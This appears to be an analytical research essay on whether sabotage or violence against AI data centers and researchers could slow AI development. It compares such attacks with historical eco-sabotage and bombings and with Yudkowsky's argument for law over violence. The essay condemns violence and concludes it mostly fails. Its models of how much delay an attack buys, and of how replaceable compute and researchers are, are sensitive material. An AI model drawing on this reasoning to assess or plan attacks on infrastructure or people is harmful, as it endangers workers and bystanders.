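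All of these sums are money that developers planned to spend, often over many years, rather than losses like the fire damage at Vail. But they still represent impressive visible success, because residents can point to an empty field where a data center was going to be. Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. People who can win this way at a council meeting have less reason to consider sabotage, although that did not prevent the shooting in Indianapolis.

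### What the votes and polls measure

Elections provide a rougher check on whether this feeling extends beyond the organized groups. In June 2026, Monterey Park became the first American city whose voters banned data centers outright. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports the official result as 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%. The measure's declared aims were all material or environmental: to "protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates (*LA-area city sees first voter-approved measure to ban data centers*, 2026).

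Then, on 3 November, dozens of places voted on data centers. Rogelberg reports that Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, and that only Harwood's result favored the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a lower CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Redbud and CNBC presumably used different rules about what to include, but the difference hardly matters because nearly all the results went against the industry.

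Even Harwood may not be an exception. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large developments in general. The proposal would not have affected the data center already under construction. Greenwood reports that the mayor, who opposed the proposal, did not accept that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. A voter could have disliked the data center and still thought the new rules were a bad way to run a small town.

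The near-sweep also exaggerates how one-sided the country is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Polls avoid that problem and show a clear but smaller majority. Gallup's March 2026 poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure, perhaps because the question was worded differently.

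We can't tell from either figure how many of those people worry about extinction. A person who expects AI to kill everyone and a person who expects a higher power bill would both say that they oppose the building. Lubrano notes that public data show widespread worry about jobs, the environment and even existential risk, but not which of these worries would get someone to a meeting. People may sincerely say in a survey that they worry about extinction, yet go to a meeting only about their power bill. To separate these motives, a pollster would have to ask the same people about extinction, jobs, bills and pollution, and then ask which one had changed how they voted or what they did.

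For now, the better evidence on motives is the reasons opponents give in writing when they have to. In Monterey Park and Harwood, they wrote about air, water, noise and bills. This evidence is imperfect, since a campaigner who feared superintelligence might still choose arguments that a neighbor would accept. But it suggests that catastrophic-risk activists should be cautious about counting data center opponents as allies on extinction. It is also a reason not to use the size of the local movement to estimate how many people might be willing to act against frontier labs.

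### Did fear of a future catastrophe cause the attacks in Mexico?

A series of bombings in Mexico suggests that a merely predicted harm can drive people to violence, even if checkable harms draw the crowds. In April 2011, a group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery (ITS, from its Spanish name) began attacking universities that did research in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. *Armed Resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a feature in *Nature*, lists six bombs or incendiary devices that year, including one sent to Greenpeace Mexico, which the group considered too soft.

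Accounts differ on whether the group killed anyone. According to Phillips, the first bomb wounded a security guard. In August, another bomb injured two researchers at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's campus in Mexico City. Alejandro Aceves López, who worked on robotics, suffered a pierced lung. Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist whom the group had singled out for his administrative role, suffered burns and a burst eardrum. Physics Today (2011) describes the same two casualties, drawing on an essay by Herrera's brother. In December, a teacher in Pachuca was slightly burned. All four survived, though police thought the August bomb could have killed dozens if it had gone off completely.

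Lubrano, however, lists the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 among the group's attacks. The only death close to that description is that of Ernesto Méndez Salinas, who was shot dead in November 2011. A staff record from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), *Ernesto Mendez Salinas*, places him at its Institute of Biotechnology and lists his fields as biochemistry, biotechnology and microbiology. At the time, the university's president called him a victim of the country's "climate of violence", according to Justice in Mexico, a research project on crime and the rule of law. ITS claimed the killing only much later, according to Business Insider's *Mexican Anarchists Are Blowing Up Scientists And The Government Is Freaked* (2013).

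Mexican authorities attributed the murder to a criminal gang with no connection to the group. ITS also has a record of claiming other people's crimes. In 2016 it said it had shot an official in the university's chemistry faculty, but investigators found that a coworker had stabbed him during an argument. Later accounts most likely merged the nanotechnology researchers who survived ITS's bombs with a murdered biotechnologist whom ITS probably did not kill. Lubrano's total of 48 attacks needs similar caution because it is based on the group's own claims of responsibility.

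The absence of a confirmed death doesn't show that predictions are harmless, because somebody who mails a bomb to a scientist is willing to kill. Researchers still need to check whether a prediction was the motive.

ITS was to some extent reacting to a predicted harm. In claiming the August bomb, it wrote that nanotechnology could cause environmental "nanocontamination", which it expected but could not point to. Gizmodo's *Anti-Nanotech Terrorists Are Bombing Professors* reported that the attackers thought nanotechnology would end the world. Writers who cite the case as a forerunner of violence over AI usually have in mind a more specific fear, the "grey goo" scenario in which tiny robots replicate uncontrollably. There is less evidence that ITS held this fear. Phillips connects grey goo with the ETC Group, a Canadian nonprofit that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research, had no links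 to ITS and condemned the bombings. But he also reports that, according to Barbara Harthorn, who studied public attitudes to nanotechnology, most environmental groups avoided the speculative scenarios found in the writings of both ETC and ITS.

The prediction may also have influenced the choice of target more than the decision to use violence. Mexican intelligence services told Phillips that eco-anarchist groups had been active for about a decade and had started by blowing up bank machines to protest the economic and political system. Around 2008 some of them came to believe that industrial civilization had to be dismantled. They were anxious about cloning, genetic engineering and several other fields, and treated nanotechnology as a symbol of the rest. If the bombers came from these circles, they were probably ready to use explosives before they had a theory about nanoparticles. Meanwhile,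 the ETC Group took the speculative dangers seriously for years and published reports about them.

This makes the case weaker evidence of what fear of extinction alone leads people to do, but it still refutes the strong claim, because it shows that people can attack scientists over a harm nobody has yet suffered. If prosecutors are right about the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man has since done the same over AI.

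The bombings had little visible effect on the research. The scientists Phillips interviewed insisted they would carry on. They had good reason to sound undeterred, and Herrera did leave his post as director of the technology park, but enrollment in Mexican nanotechnology programs rose from 500 students in 2011 to 800 in 2012. ETC's Latin America director thought the attacks had helped nanotechnology by reducing the debate to a choice between the technology and the bomb.

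Militants opposed to nanotechnology also never had much of an engaged public to win over or alienate. In 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009, more than half of respondents on average said they knew "nothing at all" about it. By contrast, a person who turns violent today over the risk of extinction from AI can find hundreds of local groups already fighting the industry's buildings. Most members of these groups want less noise or lower bills, and after an attack they would have to explain to their local council that they weren't involved.

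## Does stopping part of the activity prevent part of the harm?

Residents who stop a data center get the quiet they wanted, even if the developer builds it in the next county. Environmental and animal-rights activists could also count partial successes, since saving one forest protected it even if others were logged. The benefit of stopping only part of the AI industry is less clear for someone who fears human extinction.

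Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks unlawful violence, whether against property or people, could not prevent the catastrophe he fears from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Some people say that anyone who shares this belief ought to favor violence, and Yudkowsky (2026) replied to them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

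### Yudkowsky's argument

If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally let them and the seller decide. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks it needs an international agreement. If Iceland alone allowed the necessary data centers, a system built there could still kill people in every country that had banned them.

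He expects that if AI development lost one executive, researcher or company, others would take over the work, so the loss would hardly affect when superintelligence arrives.

He thinks AI differs from other causes in this respect. Environmentalists who prevent one coal plant leave the world slightly cooler a century later. Opponents of abortion who get their state to ban it might prevent a thousand abortions a year, which they would consider a solid achievement. In these cases, twice the effort brings roughly twice the result. But he argues that stopping 5% of AI research today would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay would also be less than 5% of the remaining time, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of researchers.

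Yudkowsky concludes that only law could work, because only law could apply everywhere. His institute has drafted a treaty that would gather the specialized chips behind large AI models into a limited number of internationally supervised data centers. States would enforce it, in the last resort by an airstrike on a data center that violated the ban. He considers this very different from a firebombing, since people can learn what a law forbids and avoid force by complying, but nobody can predict what an angry stranger will do. A reader living in Russia objected that some governments deliberately write laws that everybody breaks, so that officials can punish whomever they like. Yudkowsky was describing a state that works well, so the objection limits where his distinction applies but doesn't refute it.

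His historical model is nuclear arms control. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for an international regime against proliferation rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would not have removed countries' incentive to build bombs. Another reader pointed out that governments agreed to limits only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger, and that frontier AI has not yet caused anything comparable.

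The comparison with coal shows only that a partial stop delays the harm. Yudkowsky's conclusion that violence is useless also requires either that the delay has little value or that violence makes a treaty less likely. He does believe that violence harms his cause, and most of the argument depends on that belief.

### One coal plant and one laboratory animal

The climate half of the comparison is easy to check. According to the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The relationship is nearly linear. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year for 30 years emits 0.12 billion tonnes in total, so it adds:

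0.12 / 1,000 × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.00005 °C

Nobody could measure such a small change, but closing a thousand such plants would avoid about 0.05 °C of warming, assuming no other plant takes over the lost output. If other coal plants replaced half of it, the benefit would be half as large, which is still proportional to what the campaigners achieved.

However, the linear relationship is between emissions and temperature, not emissions and damage. The IPCC cannot rule out tipping points, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, so climate change may have thresholds too. But nobody knows exactly where they lie, so a partial success still has some expected value, because every small reduction in warming slightly lowers the chance of crossing one.

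The more important difference is that emissions can end. The IPCC finds that temperatures stabilize only once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and closing a plant lowers the total emitted by then. If emissions never reached zero, closing the plant would only delay each further step of warming. The world emits around 40 billion tonnes a year, so avoiding the plant's 0.12 billion tonnes would make the delay roughly one day. Yudkowsky expects stopping part of AI research to have only this delaying effect. He thinks the research will continue until it produces superintelligence unless somebody stops it everywhere, and that a smaller research effort will just take longer to get there.

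Harm to animals is even more clearly linear than warming. Animal testing has no threshold at which the outcome changes from everyone being safe to everyone dying. If activists remove ten dogs from a laboratory, those ten escape the experiments even if thousands of others remain, and removing twenty would help twice as many. The total harm falls, however, only if the laboratory doesn't replace them.

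Much of the opposition to AI also concerns harms of this linear kind. Yudkowsky accepts that a state that bans data centers may keep its electricity cheaper for a while. But he thinks driving an AI company out of a city would not protect jobs there from a system running somewhere else. His argument therefore counts strongly against copying the ELF to prevent extinction, and in a similar way against copying it to save jobs. It barely applies to sabotage over power bills, so an objection to that would have to rest on other grounds.

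### What would a few weeks' delay be worth?

A delay could prevent a catastrophe if something else removes the danger in the meantime. A simple model shows how much this might matter. All of its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a binding treaty would remove the danger completely.

Suppose the danger will arrive in three years. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a school of thought on which a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Suppose also that a treaty could arrive at any time, at a constant rate *r* of 0.05 a year. The chance that it arrives within *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*rT*), which is 13.9% for *T* = 3.

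If an act of sabotage delays the danger by 0.1 year, or about five weeks, and has no other effect, *T* rises to 3.1 and the chance of a treaty in time rises to 14.4%. But the same act might turn legislators against the people asking for a treaty. If this backlash cuts *r* to 0.04, the chance falls to 11.7%, even with the extra five weeks. The net loss is about five times the gain from the delay alone.

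A much smaller backlash would be enough to cancel the gain. The chance of a treaty depends only on *r* multiplied by *T*, so if *T* grows from 3 to 3.1, the two effects balance when *r* falls by 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. In general, a delay of *d* years gains nothing if it reduces the treaty rate by a fraction *d*/(*T* + *d*). This fraction doesn't depend on the original value of *r*, so it is the same whether one thinks a treaty is likely or nearly hopeless. It is small because the delay adds only five weeks, while the backlash lowers the chance of a treaty during the whole three years.

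The answer does depend on the length of the delay and on how far away the danger is:

| Delay | Fall in treaty rate that cancels it, danger in 3 years | Fall in treaty rate that cancels it, danger in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 year | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 year | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 year | 25.0% | 9.1% |

Someone who expected a year's delay could therefore tolerate quite a large backlash, but even 0.1 year looks high for a single attack. Suppose that 5% of the world's AI research disappeared for all three years and nobody replaced it. If progress slowed in proportion, three years of progress would take 3/0.95, or 3.16, years, a delay of about eight weeks. If the speed of progress instead depends on the square root of the amount of research, a crude way to represent diminishing returns, the delay would be about four weeks. None of the four attacks linked to AI so far stopped anything close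 to 5% of research.

The constant rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Governments may take AI much more seriously as the danger approaches, in which case extra time at the end would be worth more than in the model. If the rate averaged 0.05 over the three years but would be 0.20 during the extra five weeks, the chance of a treaty in time would rise from 13.9% to 15.6%, and a backlash of about 12% would cancel the gain. But an attack shortly before a treaty vote might do unusually great damage to the treaty's prospects.

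The model also assumes that the political effect of an attack is negative. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that terrorism draws attention to a cause and frightens people into changing their behavior. Another replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a worldwide ban would need. If attention raised the treaty rate by 3%, it would be worth about as much as the five weeks. Whether the political effect is positive or negative therefore matters more than the delay, and invented numbers can't settle that without evidence about how the public and governments respond to militants.

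### Is a little help the same as no help?

Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if a partial stop had no value. He argues that desperation does not make violence effective, and compares it to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would not help the child however certain the parents were of the diagnosis.

Several readers who accepted his conclusion thought this went too far. One suggested that someone who attacks an AI executive does have a causal theory, although a poor one, in which the executive contributes to the race and removing him would gain time. This reader thought a fairer comparison would be a parent who attacks cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, so one would have to explain where the parent's reasoning goes wrong, and that explanation might persuade someone who reasons this way.

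Another reader distinguished the claim that individual violence doesn't help at all from the claim that it has a lower expected value than nonviolent action. The reader warned that Yudkowsky risked making his essay look persuasive rather than rational by overstating the case. A third argued that anything that slows progress is probably good if more time leads to a better outcome. If Google's AI lab shut down while it was ahead, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

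These readers are right that a delay has some value. In the model it is worth 0.4 percentage points, and five more weeks of life are worth having in any case. But anyone deciding whether violence would help needs to know its total effect, including its effect on the treaty, and what else the person committing it could have done. A small benefit is a poor argument for an act likely to do great harm, even before considering the victims.

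A writer on the forum where Yudkowsky's essay appeared argued that sabotage on a far larger scale would not escape the problem, because thousands of people would have to coordinate in secret. Campaigners for a treaty also need a great deal of coordination, but they can do it openly and build up from smaller laws. The writer thought a worldwide ban, however unlikely it may be, would be much easier to achieve than sabotage on that scale.

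If partial measures are worthless, Yudkowsky's argument also seems to count against national laws, since a ban in one country would leave the others free to continue. He made this point himself when asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers. The proposal's drafters later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he was delighted that his comment might have influenced them. His position is consistent if a national law can be a step toward a universal one. Other countries can copy a law or make it a condition of trade, but burning down a building gives them no rule to adopt.

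In the fall of 2026, people worried about AI had a similar argument about stopping lawfully. It concerned SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and publicly explain why. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to work on its safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik objects that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the same race that more openly nationalistic technologists favor.

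This dispute depends largely on what rivals do when one company stops. But it shows that people who share Yudkowsky's fear disagree about whether a lawful partial stop is pointless. In the model, a researcher who resigns might barely delay the danger but still raise *r* by persuading a legislator. Giving up a salary is also good evidence of the researcher's sincerity, whereas a firebomb mostly gives the public a reason to fear the person who threw it.

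### Should opponents of violence argue that it fails?

Many people consider these calculations irrelevant. After the firebomb attack on Altman's home, Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "violence is wrong regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, calls it ineffective and says it would be immoral even if it worked.

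Some critics suspect that anyone who condemns violence because it fails would presumably support it if it succeeded. Some of them asked Yudkowsky directly whether this was true of him. He denied having said any such thing and pointed to his older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". It argues that people are very good at finding noble reasons for harmful acts, so anyone who concludes that a good end justifies a terrible means should distrust their own reasoning.

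Mowshowitz's simpler answer is that nearly everyone already agrees such attacks are immoral, so people focus on the less obvious claim that the attacks don't work. He thinks it is absurd to treat people as secret supporters of violence because they didn't add that they would reject it even if it worked.

Yudkowsky is logically right, because "this would fail" does not imply "this would be acceptable if it succeeded". Still, one sympathetic reader of his essay explained why the long practical argument makes people uneasy. Most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. Someone who instead gives several pages of reasoning seems to have abandoned ordinary morality, and listeners can't tell where the reasoning will lead next. The reader thought there was probably a deep reason for ordinary morality to hold even in an emergency, since people need to trust one another most when the stakes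 are highest, but was not confident of this.

Flat condemnation has a weakness too, because it is least likely to persuade the few people who have already decided that the stakes excuse killing. The writer who considered larger-scale sabotage complained that absolute statements like Mowshowitz's would not answer people who believed violence could be effective. Such people may listen only to the practical argument, which is a good reason to make it well and not exaggerate it.

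Some people who want AI to advance faster use the same reasoning to taunt those who fear extinction. Mowshowitz collected posts saying that people with this fear who don't resort to violence must be cowards or must not believe what they say. Targets of the taunt can either support violence and become a menace or reject it and look insincere. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky adds that opponents would not goad his side into violence unless they expected to benefit. His argument has some force, but people who post insults online have often not thought through the consequences.

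Others blame the belief itself. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* asserts that the movement that warned of extinction has "spawned a new wave of political violence", and counts two attacks on Altman's home in one weekend. According to Mowshowitz, however, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the second incident had no connection with Altman. That leaves one accused man, who has pleaded not guilty. Even if a belief did lead several people to violence, that would not be evidence that the belief is false. Yudkowsky makes this point sarcastically by imagining that the laws of physics rule out any danger that could be used to justify violence.

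The practical and moral arguments support each other more than the dispute suggests. The model's result depends on guesses about the delay and the backlash, and an angry or frightened person can easily overestimate the delay and underestimate the backlash. This is the unilateralist's curse again. If 1,000 people did the calculation and 990 rightly rejected violence, the other ten might still act. People who know this have a reason to rule out violence before calculating, because any of them could be among the ten.

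## Can data centers and researchers be replaced more easily than the earlier targets?

Computing can move to another site and a ski resort can't, although a shortage of chips and power limits how much computing can move at once. But sabotage seldom closed the older targets either. Owners who couldn't move had to rebuild or give up, and most owners in the best-documented cases rebuilt. The mobility of computing is therefore weak evidence that sabotage would work less well against AI than it did against the older targets.

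### What happened to the places that militants attacked?

The fires at Vail in October 1998 destroyed five buildings, including the resort's main mountain restaurant, and damaged three chairlifts. Wharton (2002), a senior vice president of Vail Resorts, told Congress that the company had spent over seven years getting approval for the expansion that the ELF wanted to stop. Workers had begun cutting trees three days before the fires. High Country News' *Vail fires outrage community*, written soon after the fires, reported that the arson delayed the groundbreaking only briefly and would eliminate none of the 5,000 peak-season jobs.

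Vail lost the restaurant for one season and then rebuilt it much larger, according to Denver7's *The night Vail Mountain was set ablaze* (2023), and the expansion opened in 2000. Vail Resorts spent $10.1 million on the restaurant and related repairs in the year ending July 2000.

The fires at Vail are weak evidence for the ELF's claim that "decreasing profits by destroying property has been very effective". In its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (1999), Vail Resorts blamed the fires, poor snow and an unfavorable Canadian exchange rate for a 2.3% fall in visits to its four ski resorts the following season. But visits to all Colorado resorts fell by more, 4.8%. The fires seem to have kept few skiers away, if any, although the total for four resorts could hide a sharper drop at Vail itself.

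University laboratories took longer to recover. An ELF fire at Michigan State University in 1999 did more than $1 million of damage, and staff worked in other buildings during about a year of repairs (The State News, 2010). In May 2001, the ELF burned down most of Merrill Hall, a horticulture building at the University of Washington, causing a $4.1 million loss (University of Washington Magazine, *Arsonists destroy Merrill Hall in $4.1 million blaze*). The replacement opened almost four years later, cost $7.2 million, and had 20,000 square feet, up from 17,000 (University of Washington, *From the ashes Center for Urban Horticulture dedicates Merrill Hall Jan 19*, 2005). More than $1 million of that cost came from donations for a bigger and greener building, so the price is a poor measure of the damage.

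The arsonists targeted the work of Toby Bradshaw, a plant geneticist who studied poplars. They thought he was genetically engineering trees, but the university's account says he wasn't. University of Washington Magazine's *Urban horticulture center rises from the ashes after arson* gives more detail. He used traditional breeding in his own research, but he also had about 80 engineered aspens from a collaboration growing elsewhere at the center. The fire set back his work less than anyone else's, because he had copies of his data elsewhere and his seeds and DNA stocks survived.

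His colleagues, who did not work on tree genetics, fared worse. Sarah Reichard was trying to save the showy stickseed, a very rare wildflower. Only seven of her 100 cuttings survived, and she estimated that she lost a full year of work. Kern Ewing, a wetland ecologist, said that only the most basic research had been possible for four years. A new building can make the recovery look more complete than it was. Yet Tom Hinckley, who directed the center at the time, said he would not undo the fire if he could, because he thought the new building had increased the center's influence.

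### Why did Cambridge give up and Oxford continue?

In January 2004, Cambridge University dropped its plan for what would have been Europe's largest primate research laboratory before building anything. The estimated cost had risen from £24 million to more than £32 million, partly because of the security needed against animal-rights campaigners (Fazackerley, 2004, *Primate centre 'was set to fail'*). The university was also expecting a £19 million deficit over two years (Arthur, 2004, *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*). The campaigners contributed to the decision, but a richer university might have gone ahead and paid the higher cost.

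An anti-vivisection group said the decision would save thousands of monkeys. That would be true only if the same experiments were not done elsewhere, which nobody could know yet. Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, expected that they would be. He said the building might be gone, but "we will not lose the science". The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that had offered the original £24 million, returned the money to its general funds and said it would continue to support primate research. Some people speculated that it would divide the sum among several less conspicuous projects.

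Activists then turned to Oxford, where construction of a new animal laboratory had begun at the end of 2003. Contractors left in July 2004 after harassment and arson (Laursen, *Oxford Cagey About New Animal Labs*). Work stopped for 16 months. The university obtained an injunction against protesters, the government paid for extra security, and the building opened on 11 November 2008 (Dolgin, 2008, *Oxford opens animal lab*). Times Higher Education's *Public cash to secure future of animal labs* (2006) seems to date the start of the stoppage to July 2005, but it also says the builders returned in November 2005, which fits a 16-month gap only if they left in 2004.

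Oxford insiders told Times Higher Education that the government had committed up to £100 million to protect the laboratory, about five times the £18 million that the university first expected the building to cost. The only official figure, from the Home Office's *Cost of policing Oxford University animal research centre* (2010), is £16.3 million for policing over four financial years. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the larger sum was a ceiling and may have covered more than police. But even the official figure is close to the building's original estimate.

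The delay probably did little for the animals. According to the University of Oxford's *Biomedical research at Oxford University enters new era*, Oxford wanted the new building to rehouse animals from older facilities around the university. Those facilities stayed open until the new one was ready, so researchers could keep using them. The university's *The Biomedical Sciences Building* describes larger housing and better veterinary care in the new laboratory. If that is accurate, the militants mainly kept animals in worse conditions for longer.

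| Site | What happened | Outcome | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vail resort | Arson, 1998 | Rebuilt larger, expansion opened | One season for the restaurant |
| Michigan State University | Arson, 1999 | Repaired | About a year |
| University of Washington | Arson, 2001 | Rebuilt larger | Nearly four years |
| Cambridge primate center | Protests and security fears | Abandoned before construction, 2004 | Never built |
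| Oxford laboratory | Harassment and arson, 2004 | Opened in 2008 | 16 months to nearly two years |

The five cases in the table are famous, and their owners had money or government backing. The Hill Grove cat farm had neither and closed, so the table can't be used to estimate how often sabotage fails.

The cases suggest that a fixed site gives its owner a reason to persist. Vail Resorts could not have put that ski terrain anywhere else. A data center developer can usually give up a site and build the project in another county, which is probably one reason residents now win so many local disputes by lawful means.

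### How much did Tesla lose in eight days?

Cars are easy to count, so the 2024 attack on Tesla's plant at Grünheide gives a better measure of lost production than a fire at a laboratory. The factory lost its electricity on 5 March. Power returned on the evening of Monday the 11th, and production restarted on Wednesday the 13th, according to DW's *Germany* (2024). According to a second DW report, the plant lost 1,000 cars of output a day, or about 8,000 in all if every day counted as a working day.

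The cost is less certain than the duration. On the first day, plant manager Andre Thierig predicted a loss "in the high nine-digit euro range", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tesla evacuates its Germany plant. Musk blames 'eco-terrorists' for suspected arson* (2024). Read literally, that means at least €500 million, which works out at:

€500,000,000 / 8,000 cars = €62,500 per car

That is probably more than Tesla charged for most of the cars it built there. Lost sales also exceed lost profit, because a company keeps the parts for any car it doesn't build and can make up some of the production later. Thierig gave his figure before anyone knew how long the stoppage would last, so it is best treated as an early guess by the victim. But even €100 million would exceed the FBI's total for the ELF and the ALF.

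The attack was therefore unusually costly for a single act of sabotage, but if it was meant to stop Tesla making cars in Brandenburg, it did so for only eight days. Tesla then reopened the plant, and its 12,500 employees went back to work.

### Why computing moves more easily

An AI company can often move its work to another site for a week, which Tesla could not do with its production line, because the AI company's most valuable product is information. A trained model is a set of files, and any data center with suitable chips can run a copy. Engineers also save a model's state at intervals during training, so if they are interrupted, they lose the work done since the last save and the time needed to find other machines. Bradshaw's data survived the Seattle fire because there were copies elsewhere, whereas the stickseed cuttings existed in only one place.

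The war with Iran has been a much harsher test of whether data centers can be replaced than any sabotage. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit several data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that the affected sites were still offline six months later. By then, AWS had concluded that it could not recover data held only in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively out of service.

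The damaged data centers were still out of use, but AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS's total revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the strikes, which put it on course for a record year.

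The word "most" comes from the company, which gave no number. Customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere lost it. The customers were also using general cloud services, and a large training run is harder to move than a website or payroll system because it needs a large number of linked chips at once. Still, a state's armed forces did this damage, and the ELF never did anything on a comparable scale. A small cell that sets a fire seems unlikely to have a more lasting effect on a company of this kind.

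### What if every chip is already busy?

Computing work can move to another data center only if that center has spare capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is, and that Amazon is spending now but expects returns in two to four years. The largest data centers take years to plan, build and connect to enough electricity. Developers can speed this up only partly by spending more, because they are all trying to buy the same chips and power.

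Companies building data centers have plenty of money. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and planned to spend about $18 billion that year in Louisiana. Its total budget works out to roughly $25 million an hour, about the value in today's money of the $12 million of assets that burned at Vail. Opposition to data centers has led to many cancellations without stopping other construction. By Heatmap's count, developers cancelled more than $260 billion worth of projects in the first nine months of 2026, though they would have spent that money over many years.

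When spare capacity runs out, moving one job means that another has to wait. The loss of a site then does reduce the total amount of computing, and the practical question is how long the company needs to make up the difference. Suppose its capacity grows by half every year and it permanently loses a share *s* of it. The time it needs to grow back to where it was is:

ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(1.5) years

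This comes to about 18 days for a company that loses 2% of its capacity and about three months for one that loses 10%. The growth rate and both percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that growth continues at the same pace after the loss. If chips are too scarce for the company to replace the lost ones on top of its planned purchases, it stays about that far behind its original schedule.

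Three months is more than a trivial delay, so the claim that compute is easily replaceable needs some qualification. It is truer of a company with many sites than of one with few. But the example assumes that the company permanently loses all of a site's capacity, whereas the 2024 attack stopped Tesla's factory for eight days. The company can also choose which work to delay. It would presumably delay some customer's routine jobs to protect the projects it considered most important, which are likely to be the ones that someone afraid of superintelligence most wants to stop.

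During a shortage, losing a data center also raises prices for everyone who rents computing, including hospitals, universities and researchers who work on AI safety. Frontier labs can usually outbid them, so an attack that reduced the total supply could do the most harm to people who have no part in building advanced AI. The fire at Merrill Hall similarly did more harm to a botanist trying to save a wildflower than to the geneticist whose work had provoked it.

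### What happens when a researcher leaves under threat?

Threats have driven individual scientists to give up their research. Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied vision in monkeys. Activists harassed him and his family at home, and in June 2006 militants left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues on her elderly neighbor's doorstep. That August, Ringach gave up research on primates. He wrote to the activists, "You win," and asked them to leave his family alone.

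The people who had threatened Ringach got all they could have wanted from one person, but the field continued without him. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 76,000 primates in American research in 2017, then a record. Ringach later began studying vision in mice and defending animal research publicly. When another UCLA scientist, David Jentsch, had his car burned in 2009, he responded by organizing a rally in support of animal research.

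We can learn little from the number of animals, though, about which experiments scientists stopped doing, or about students who chose another subject because they had heard what happened to Ringach. A field can also grow more slowly than it would have without intimidation. Enrollment in Mexico's nanotechnology programs rose after the bombings there, for example, but nobody knows how much faster it would have risen without them. Intimidation probably changed some careers without stopping either field, but its effect on how fast the fields progressed is unknown.

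Bradshaw's more basic objection was that politicians and voters made the decisions the ELF was trying to influence, so burning his laboratory could not set back commercial forestry. Researchers at frontier AI labs are closer to the work that opponents fear than Bradshaw was to commercial logging. But they don't decide whether their lab exists, and the lab can replace them.

### Does enormous pay show that some AI researchers are essential?

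The signing bonuses AI labs offer suggest that some researchers are hard to replace, which seems at odds with Yudkowsky's claim that others would take over a lost researcher's work. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

However, the pay mostly reflects what a researcher is worth to a company competing with others, and a company may value a very small lead. If a new model will earn $10 billion a year, launching it a week earlier brings in about $190 million, so a researcher who makes that difference could be worth more than the $100 million bonus. But if a rival was going to launch something similar anyway, the researcher has hardly changed when the technology arrives. Companies may also bid partly because it is fashionable or to weaken a competitor, in which case the salary overstates even the researcher's value to the company.

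Google's experience offers evidence on both sides of whether AI researchers can be replaced. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and all of them had left the company by 2023. Google still makes some of the strongest models, and so do rivals that never employed most of the eight. That supports the view that nobody is essential once an idea has spread. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up of one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, and that a main reason was to get him back. This suggests that Google considered him hard to replace.

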